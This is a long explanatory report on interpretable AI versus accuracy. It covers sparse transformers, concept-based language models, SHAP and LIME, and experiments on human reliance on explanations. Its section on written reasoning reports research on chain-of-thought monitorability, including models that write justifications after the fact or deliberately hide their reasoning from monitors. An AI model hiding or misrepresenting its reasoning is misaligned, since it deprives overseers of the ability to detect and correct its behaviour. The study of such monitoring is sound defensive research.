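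They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of neurons and signals, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes double marks from single ones, and an attention head (which copies information across the text) carries the second neuron's signal to the place where the quotation should close. When the researchers removed the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

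Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability, and few explanations of neural networks have passed such a demanding test.

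Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, which are easier to explain, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

When a model's size is fixed, removing more weights makes its circuits smaller and easier to interpret but its predictions worse. Capability and interpretability both improve when the model gets larger and the number of non-zero weights stays the same, because the weights are spread over more neurons and each neuron has fewer connections. Gao and colleagues had not sustained this beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas ordinary language models have billions. They consider their models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", though better training methods could reduce the cost. They also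 spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and circuits for harder tasks were less tidy.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This is further evidence that sparse models are interpretable, but it doesn't make them more efficient.

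### A language model built around concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried a much cheaper approach. In February 2026 it released a model with 8 billion weights, which the announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls the first inherently interpretable language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Just before each prediction, the model splits its internal state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

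h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a sum of at most 32 concepts from a library of 33,732, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. Another program had marked these concepts in the training text. The second part, u, is a sum of at most 128 concepts that the model learned during training and that people have not labeled. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

The model's last step is linear, so the score for each possible next token (a word or part of one) splits exactly into the same three parts. If k adds 4 to a token's score, u adds 3 and ε adds 1, concepts account for 87.5% of the score. Steerling's average share was 87.6%, and it rose to 89.3% after further training to follow instructions.

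These figures overstate how much a person can read, because they count unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. The labelled concepts are also mostly topics, so knowing that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of the word "olive" doesn't show how the model put a recipe together. The 32 layers that determine which concepts are active form an ordinary transformer. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the report, likewise describes Steerling as "not a fully transparent model".

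To isolate how the concepts affect performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without them, over a thousandfold range of compute. The models with concepts did slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale. One reason is that the concept library takes up 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of one with 8 billion. The concepts also matched their labels better in larger models. This is encouraging, but it measures how well the added part works, not whether a person can follow the whole model.

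The full-size comparison uses models from other organisations. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks for the base models and six different benchmarks for the instruction-following versions.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling = 1) | Basic model (%) | Instruction-following version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
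| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs describes Steerling as within about 10% of the others on average. This is roughly right for the basic models, but only because LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, both several years old, lower the average. LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. LLaDA leads Steerling by 10 points, and by 21 after instruction training.

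Its extra compute probably explains only a little of this. Madsen and colleagues estimate that doubling the compute lowers the loss of diffusion models without concepts by about 4%. The concepts may not explain the rest, because the team found that it had also hidden too many words late in training and included too little mathematics and code. Without an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to interpretability.

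### How much the readable part leaves out

Researchers can also interpret the internal signals of an ordinary language model after it has been trained. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that XNNTAB uses to turn internal signals into features. The autoencoder also rebuilds the original signals from those features. Its training minimises the sum of two terms, one for errors in the rebuilt signals and one that keeps most features inactive (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). With fewer active features, a person has less to read, but the rebuilt signals are less accurate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that this trade-off is smooth, with no obvious best setting.

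Using the features only to monitor a model doesn't change its predictions. Researchers measure how much the features miss by replacing the model's original signals with ones rebuilt from the features, then running the rest of the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) did this to GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 presumably kept most of its abilities, since a model trained with a tenth of the compute is still capable, but it lost its advantage over such weaker models.

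Madsen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on a smaller version of Steerling with about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it without the residual, so that every prediction had to pass through concepts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation from four, accuracy was about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual, which the team kept. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Its 135,000 concepts left out information it needed for prediction, even though it had learned with concepts from the start. Such losses therefore don't come only from autoencoders translating a finished model imperfectly.

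### Written reasoning

Every leading language model now reasons before it answers, according to *Exstill* (2026), and providers let customers choose how much reasoning to pay for. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which it tries different approaches and often corrects its own mistakes. Writing these steps helps the model reach better answers, so readable text and performance go together here.

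Some of this reasoning is easier to follow than the rest, but producing it can take more compute. Researchers call a model monitorable if someone who reads its reasoning can predict or detect what it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, compares a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The two can be about equally capable, and the smaller one is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute for each answer. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". The compute needed to produce text is roughly proportional to the model's size times the length of the text. For example, if the smaller model has a quarter of the weights but writes eight times as much, each answer takes twice as much compute. That would be far less than the penalty for weight-sparse models.

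The paper behind that page, *Monitoring monitorability*, found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that training with rewards for good answers had not made them much harder to monitor. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that gains in capability sometimes came with losses in monitorability.

None of this proves that the steps a model writes match its computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measures two properties of written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Leading models scored highly on both, as judged by another language model. But a text can have full coverage even if the model reached its answer in some other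 way and wrote the text afterwards to justify it. Emmons and colleagues warn that their measure does not replace tests against models that deliberately hide their reasoning.

Some experimental models reason in lists of numbers instead of words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this limits how much of the reasoning people can see. If such models turn out to perform better, developers who require reasoning in words will have to give up some performance.

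Customers often can't read the full reasoning even now. *Beyond Training* (2026) recorded in May 2026 that OpenAI provided only summaries and that Anthropic's strongest models left the reasoning out by default. Withholding the reasoning is a commercial decision, and showing it would not make the models less accurate.

### Does any interpretable design match the strongest models of 2026?

No interpretable language model performs nearly as well as the strongest language models. Steerling trails small open models from 2024, and the best sparse transformers handle only simple patterns in code. In the strongest models, the network that produces each word is still a black box, even though these models write out their reasoning. Interpretable models do better on images. A concept bottleneck can match a black box at sorting pictures into fixed categories, provided people accept an underlying network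 that they can't interpret.

Designers have some choice about what to give up for explainability. Weight-sparse transformers are the most completely readable of these designs, but they need more compute. Steerling needs little extra compute because much of it remains unreadable. Removing the unreadable residual from a smaller version made it less accurate. Prototype networks and older concept bottlenecks lose some accuracy and are still not completely readable. A hospital that wants to classify skin lesions could therefore reasonably try a concept bottleneck before a black box, but a company that needs a general-purpose language model has no interpretable alternative of similar quality.

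## Can a black box be explained after it is trained?

Post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP explain a black box without changing its accuracy. However, the explanation may misdescribe the model, or people may draw wrong conclusions from it.

### How LIME and SHAP work

Suppose a lender's black box uses two inputs, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common. It predicts these chances of default:

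| | Normal income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 30% |
| High debt | 20% | 60% |

The average prediction is 30%. An applicant with high debt and a low income gets 60% and asks why.

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's case (1,000 in the tests by Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*) and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the applicant. If all four kinds of applicant had equal weight, the linear model would be

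predicted default (%) = 5 + 20 × (high debt) + 30 × (low income).

This gives 55% for the applicant, five points below the black box's 60%. Giving more weight to similar cases would reduce the error for this applicant but increase it for the others.

SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's 60% and the average of 30% among the inputs. Let v(J) be the average prediction when the inputs in J keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the data. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) write the share of input j, out of d inputs, as

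Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ],

where the sum covers every set J that leaves out j. With two inputs, each of the two terms has a weight of ½. The four averages are:

- v(neither) = 30
- v(high debt) = (20 + 60)/2 = 40
- v(low income) = (30 + 60)/2 = 45
- v(both) = 60

Debt therefore gets ½(40 − 30) + ½(60 − 45) = 12.5 points, and income gets ½(45 − 30) + ½(60 − 40) = 17.5. The shares always add up to the full difference, here 30 points.

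But an input's share does not measure the effect of changing that input. If the applicant paid off the debt, the prediction would fall from 60% to 30%, a drop of 30 points rather than 12.5.

The shares also depend on the reference. Instead of the average, a lender might use an approved applicant. If the reference applicant has a normal income and low debt, debt gets 20 points and income gets 30. If that applicant has high debt instead, debt gets nothing and income gets 40. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that shares that add up exactly don't show that the lender chose an appropriate reference.

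An exact calculation needs v for every combination of inputs, and 20 inputs have over a million combinations, so most general-purpose programs use samples. Even with sampling, explaining 9,000 credit predictions took about 24 hours on one graphics processor in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

### Measuring fidelity

If an explanation can make predictions of its own, researchers measure its fidelity (its match with the black box) by running both on new cases. For yes/no outputs, they can count how often the two agree. For scores, a common measure is

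R² = 1 − (average squared difference between the two) / (variance of the black box's predictions).

An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the explanation does no better than always giving the black box's average output. The linear model above is off by five points for every kind of applicant, so its mean squared error is 25. The lender's predictions have a variance of 350, so the model's R² is 1 − 25/350, or about 0.93.

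A list of SHAP shares makes no predictions for new cases, so researchers test it indirectly, for example by replacing some inputs with their averages and checking whether the model's output changes as the shares imply. Selbæk and Hammer tested five indirect measures by deliberately damaging explanations. Two reliably gave the intact explanation a better score. A third, infidelity, usually gave an explanation a better score after they had shuffled its values. The other two, which measure how concentrated the shares are on a few inputs, gave the damaged version a better score about two-thirds of the time. A good score may therefore mean little unless we know which measure produced it.

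### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She concludes that people can't trust the explanations or the black box, because they can't know which explanations are wrong.

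In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proved a version of the first step. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its outputs. Any explanation that is significantly simpler by this measure must differ from the model on some input. However, some models are larger than they need to be. If three rules could express what a forest of 500 trees computes, those rules are a short and exact explanation, and they could replace the forest, as Rudin says.

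The theorem does not specify where the explanation and the model disagree. Rao also shows that an explanation of one region can be accurate there and much simpler than an explanation of the whole model. The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post about the theorem, gives the example of a model for retinal scans whose explanation fails only for physically impossible combinations of measurements. Such an explanation would serve doctors well until a distribution shift, such as a new group of patients, introduced cases where it fails.

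Rudin concludes that an explanation that is sometimes wrong cannot be trusted, but that depends on how it is used. Suppose an explanation disagrees with a loan model on 100 of 1,000 applicants, and tests show that all 100 are self-employed. Staff could still use the explanation for applicants who are not self-employed. Even if the errors were scattered, the lender could find them by comparing the explanation's prediction with the model's for each applicant. Rudin is also stricter about explanations than about predictions, since the three-rule list she offers as an alternative to COMPAS makes wrong predictions for about a third of defendants.

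Her other example is harder to answer because the explanation gives the right output for the wrong reason. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in US arrest records, so a rule based on race could reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and history. A judge might then wrongly conclude that the model uses race, and comparing outputs wouldn't reveal the mistake. This is mainly a danger when analysts fit a second model to a black box's past predictions. The version of SHAP described above gives no credit to an input that the model ignores.

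Rudin also objects that an explanation can be correct but too incomplete to help. In one of her examples, the saliency maps of a single photo for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. She suggests calling the output of many such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

The strongest recent evidence for post-hoc explanation comes from Selbæk and Hammer's study, published in September 2026. They reasoned that if an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, their method has three steps:

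1. Compute the SHAP shares for a sample of training cases.
2. For each input, sort the cases into up to 20 groups by the input's value and average its shares within each group. Joining the averages gives one curve per input.
3. For a new case, read off each curve at the case's value and add the results to the average prediction.

In the lender's example, high debt gets 12.5 points when income is low and 7.5 when it is normal, so its curve shows the average, 10. The average for low income is 15. For the applicant with both, the rebuilt prediction is 30 + 10 + 15 = 55%, compared with the black box's 60%.

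They did the same with LIME and with partial dependence, which plots what the average prediction would be if everyone had the same value of one input. They tested four kinds of black box on 13 real data sets. The AUCs below are averages over the eight data sets with yes/no outcomes, and the R² values cover all 13.

| Predictor | AUC | R² against the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | 1 |
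| Spline GAM | 0.900 | not given |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | not given |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

The interpretable alternative, a spline GAM, uses smooth curves and has an AUC 0.017 below the black box's. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP is 0.022 below the black box and only 0.005 below the GAM. Selbæk and Hammer say this is some evidence against Rudin's position, although it doesn't settle the debate. A team can keep the black box's accuracy and still get explanations that contain nearly as much information about the outcome as the GAM would.

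But the black box is more accurate than the GAM because it uses combinations of inputs, which separate curves can't show. An auditor who reads the curves learns roughly what a GAM would have shown, and little about where the two models differ. In the earlier problem, where the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, the curves omit everything the black box learned about the inputs. The SHAP shares cancel out when averaged, so both curves are flat and the rebuilt model predicts 50% for everybody.

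The AUCs also make the explanations look more faithful than they are. The linear model was never fitted to the black box's outputs, yet it has a higher AUC than the predictor rebuilt from LIME. The R² values are a better guide to faithfulness, and even the SHAP curves miss a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions. The study may also overstate how much predictive performance is lost by using an interpretable model, because it didn't test an explainable boosting machine, which can include interactions between pairs of inputs.

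Correlated inputs make these explanations less reliable. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model. When inputs are correlated, the method tests the model on unrealistic cases, such as a person two metres tall who weighs 40 kilograms. On artificial data where every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.85, the curves reproduced tree-based models with an R² of about 0.9, but the R² for a neural network was only 0.54. The researchers suggest that trees give moderate outputs for unrealistic cases, while neural networks can give extreme ones.

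They estimate the loss by rescaling the curves to fit the black box and measuring how much R² improves. At the correlations typical of real tabular data, they estimate a loss of 1–2% of R². The loss appears larger for partial dependence on their own real data, where rescaling raised R² from 0.702 to 0.805, or by about 15%. For SHAP, R² rose only from 0.798 to 0.823.

### Limits on explaining one prediction

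These results concern average curves, but someone refused a loan wants an explanation of one decision. SHAP explains a single prediction by comparing the person with everybody in the data, which doesn't show what a small change would do. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age alone, and the risk peaks at 20 and then falls. A 30-year-old may still have an above-average risk, so SHAP gives age a positive share. Getting older would lower the prediction, but a reader could easily take the positive share to mean the opposite.

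Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues generalized this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline and which treat each part of an additive model separately. If we know only that the model belongs to a flexible class, such as neural networks, none of these methods can be guaranteed to do better than guessing at how the output responds to a change in one input. Even for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a chosen at random, the share had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks, SHAP was close to guessing on both tabular data and images. LIME could do better on simple tabular data but not on images.

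Günther and colleagues asked whether people can learn anything about a model's other predictions from an explanation of one. They proved that for decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP provides no such information. For any finite list of other cases and any choice of outputs for them, some tree produces those outputs while keeping the same prediction and SHAP shares for the original case. SHAP does provide information if the depth has a known limit. Real trees have limited depth, so the theorem doesn't make SHAP worthless in practice, but a loan applicant usually doesn't know how complex the lender's model is.

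Correlated inputs cause a further problem when a lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can match each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two equally good models rank income and debt in opposite orders, a ranking that matches each model has to change when one replaces the other. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves some inputs tied. A ranking can still be faithful to the one model a lender uses. Interpretable models have a similar problem, as the conflicting GAM curves for race showed.

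### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods. On a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When a separate group had to choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

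Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because the methods measure different things. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* describes a boosted-tree model trained on 20 inputs of pure noise. SHAP correctly showed that the model used these inputs. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling an input reduces accuracy on new cases, also correctly showed that none of them improved that accuracy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore advises checking that two methods compute the same quantity before interpreting a disagreement between them.

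A single method can also give different explanations for the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same neural network for the same loan applicant, whom the model confidently rejected. The first run's top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second run's were savings, the checking account and credit history. The model hadn't changed, but each run had drawn a different sample of 100 people to fill in the missing inputs. They found such differences across several data sets and models, even for confident predictions. Larger samples can reduce the differences but take longer to compute.

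LIME can be even less stable. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found it 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs on a random forest that predicted income.

### Which purposes do post-hoc explanations serve?

Post-hoc explanations work well for finding faults, because engineers can check what they suggest. If an explanation shows that a chest X-ray model relies on the word "portable", an engineer can erase the word and see whether the prediction changes. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model many times on altered cases can show whether an input matters more reliably than SHAP does. A wrong lead wastes some time but does little harm. Disagreement between explanations can also be useful, and *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a sign that an analyst should look more closely. But an explanation that shows no fault doesn't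 prove there is none, since an input with a SHAP share of zero can still affect the output.

They also summarize trends reasonably well. The curves rebuilt from SHAP captured about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, enough to show broadly how predicted risk changes with age or debt. The summary is weakest where inputs interact.

Explanations produced after training are much worse at telling a person the exact reason for a decision, which the law sometimes requires. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses one procedure for explaining credit refusals. It groups related inputs, compares the applicant with an approved one, and reports the groups that account for the largest shares of the difference in the model's output. The result depends on which approved applicant is chosen as the reference. A large share for "revolving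 credit" also doesn't reveal whether the applicant's balance was too high or the credit limit too low. An additive model avoids some of these problems because each input's contribution is exact and doesn't depend on the others, but the lender still has to choose a reference.

Many applicants also want to know what to change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes that SHAP and LIME don't provide this. For example, past missed payments may contribute most to a refusal, but nobody can undo them. A counterfactual explanation is more useful because it describes a similar case that the model would approve. The lender can confirm this by running that case through the model, but the result holds only for that exact case. An applicant told to save another $10,000 might take two years, and the model might refuse her at 34 even though it would have approved her at 32 with the same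 savings.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that lenders also state where an explanation holds. Their sample card, built from German credit data, advises an applicant to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice still holds if she saves more, but may fail if she opens a checking account or changes her job. This applies the idea of tolerating known errors in known places. However, the card explains a single decision tree, for which such guarantees are easier to work out than for a large black box.

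## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

When a person makes decisions with a model's advice, the accuracy of those decisions is what matters. An explanation can improve accuracy by helping the person notice the model's mistakes, or reduce it by making those mistakes more convincing. In most experiments, people given explanations have decided about as accurately as people shown only the model's output. Explanations have helped most when people could check them.

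### How accurate are a person and a model together?

Suppose a model gives the right answer in a share a of cases. A person accepts a share G of its right answers and corrects a share R of its wrong ones. The share of final decisions that are right is then

aG + (1 − a)R.

Someone who always follows the model accepts all of its right answers (G = 1) and corrects none of its wrong ones (R = 0), so they are right as often as the model. If the model is 90% accurate and a doctor accepts 95% of its right answers, she has to correct 45% of its wrong ones to match its accuracy. If she corrects only 20%, her decisions are 87.5% accurate, which is worse than the model alone.

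A less accurate model can therefore lead to better decisions. Suppose an interpretable model is only 88% accurate, but the doctor sees enough of its reasoning to correct half of its mistakes. If she still accepts 95% of its right answers, her decisions are 89.6% accurate. Only experiments can show whether explanations help people this much in practice.

### The argument for putting accuracy first

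In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Banning it would mean losing ten more lives in every hundred, which seems a lot to lose for an explanation.

The philosopher Alex London had made a similar argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and human experts often explain their own decisions badly, so he saw no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), London thought that preferring explainable but less accurate models would harm patients through missed diseases and unnecessary tests. In Stanford HAI's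 *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, also compares AI to drugs, saying that doctors don't fully know how most of the 4,900 drugs they routinely prescribe work, but trust them because of randomised trials.

The comparison with drugs supports using only black boxes that have passed similar trials. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a test of a model usually measures how well its predictions match past records. The pneumonia network described earlier did very well on past records, but relying on it might have led hospitals to send home asthma patients who then died. Hinton's example avoids this problem by assuming that we know the AI surgeon's cure rate and that the surgeon acts alone. Most medical models only advise a doctor, so we can't infer a cure rate from their accuracy. Shah also limits his argument, since he thinks the law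 should require causal explanations when models automatically deny people bail, loans or job interviews.

### What do the public and professionals prefer?

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England each spent five days on this question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the 36 jurors voted after hearing from experts. In each scenario, the jurors chose among three systems.

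| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group of jurors wrote about kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other two scenarios, jurors gave more weight to helping people learn from a decision and to finding bias.

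The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. Jurors most wanted explanations in criminal justice. The Kentucky and Broward County records suggest that a good interpretable model loses little or no accuracy in that field, so jurors who accepted a large loss of accuracy to get explanations might not have needed to.

Larger surveys also suggest that the public cares about both interpretability and accuracy. Across seven studies with 2,475 people, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found that people valued interpretability, especially when the stakes were high and resources scarce. But in those same situations, they tended to put accuracy first when they had to choose.

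Professionals who have to defend a model's output may choose a less accurate model. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, gave 40 cost experts at a German carmaker 16 versions of a realistic task, predicting how a design change would affect the cost of a car. The experts could use a model that looks up similar past products, a linear regression or a boosted model. On company data, the models' average errors were 13.8, 11.0 and 8.8 respectively on a normalised scale. The experts chose the boosted model, the most accurate, in only 26% of cases, the linear regression in 47% and the look-up model in 27%.

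Explainability mattered more to the experts when the estimated cost was 20% over target instead of 5%, and when the car was at an early stage of development. Each condition raised its importance by about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. Hammann and Wouters suggest that experts have more questions for the model in these situations, because they need to understand an overrun and justify it to managers. But the experts only said which model they would use, so we can't tell from the study whether the readable models would have led to better decisions.

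### Why an accurate model may not improve decisions

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, explanations are often needed. A person usually has the final say in high-stakes decisions, and people are bad at judging when to follow a model. They may trust it too little. In a 2023 experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

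People may also trust a model too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate made worse decisions than those whose AI was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort.

Buijsman thinks good explanations would reduce both problems by making a model's answers easier to check. They would also help after the decision. A rejected applicant can correct wrong data without an explanation, but needs one to challenge the reasoning. Engineers can fix a fault more precisely if they know its cause.

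He admits that the usual explanations, such as lists of important inputs, have done little to improve decisions in experiments. He replies that they also failed to help people predict what the model would do, so the experiments tested poor explanations and are weak evidence about real understanding. He may be right, but this makes his claim hard to test, because any explanation that fails can be called a poor one. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

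He advises using opaque models for tasks that leave the final decision explainable. For instance, one system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests rather than a final diagnosis. Doctors can then use the test results to explain their diagnosis, without referring to the model.

### Does a trade-off between models mean a conflict between values?

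London argues that hospitals should choose the most accurate model because correct diagnoses matter more than explanations. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, the philosopher Sina Fazelpour argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. Even if every interpretable model is less accurate than the best black box, a hospital that cares only about correct diagnoses might make more of them with an interpretable model, as in the example of the 88% model.

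Updating a hospital's model could also raise its overall accuracy but make doctors' decisions worse, if the model now makes mistakes on a type of case where they had learned to trust it. A slightly less accurate update that behaves as doctors expect might serve them better.

Fazelpour applies the same test to interpretability. People usually want it for some further purpose, such as safety or trust, and a simple model may not achieve that purpose. In one experiment, people lost trust in predictions when they learned that the predictions came from a simple decision tree. If the aim was to build trust, giving up accuracy for that tree would have been a waste. So the argument only means that comparing AUCs can't settle which model leads to better decisions, not that interpretable models are better in general.

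### Do people understand interpretable models better?

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether interpretable models are easier to understand than black boxes. They surveyed 168 people who worked in schools about models that predict whether a student will fail, and 168 people who worked in property about models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable model, either a tree diagram or a linear formula, and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. Everyone also saw how important each input was to the model overall.

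People had to predict the model's output for one student or house, and then name the most important input. On average, they did no better on either task with interpretable models than with black boxes, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the question at the top was the most important, although the information beside it showed otherwise. In the school survey, people predicted outputs best with the black box that had no explanation.

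The survey has several limitations. A teacher can often guess which student will fail without knowing anything about the model, so asking people to predict its output may measure their knowledge of students rather than their understanding of the model. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people misread the question about the most important input. The survey took about ten minutes, while a judge or loan officer might use the same model for years. The survey also didn't test whether people could spot the model's mistakes. Even so, the result is a useful warning that a model can be readable in principle and still confuse the people who use it.

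Bell and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy, and the best interpretable model was within about one percentage point of the best black box on both problems. But among the quarter of houses with the highest scores, which tax assessors would inspect first, XGBoost's precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best interpretable model.

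### Can explanations hide mistakes?

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research published a well-known series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments after seeing a model's predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated them. The model made large errors for unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. According to Stanford HAI, people who could see how the model worked were more likely to accept these predictions. Shah thinks seeing the calculation gave them a false sense of trust. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from what was odd about the apartment.

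Explanations gave clinicians little protection against biased AI models in a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they also saw explanations, which were heat maps on the chest X-rays. With a deliberately biased model, such as one that overpredicted pneumonia in old people, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

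In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's written explanations help people solve visual puzzles, in which they work out the missing picture in a pattern. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

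They then gave different kinds of help to separate groups of 20 students. The AI was always right on six of the ten questions. One experiment used hard visual puzzles from a pool that included some most students had got wrong in the first experiment. The other used logic questions from the US law school admission test. The table leaves out some groups from the puzzle experiment.

| Task | Help besides the AI's answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
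|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2 | 16.2 | 57.0 |
| Puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8 | 37.5 | 60.5 |
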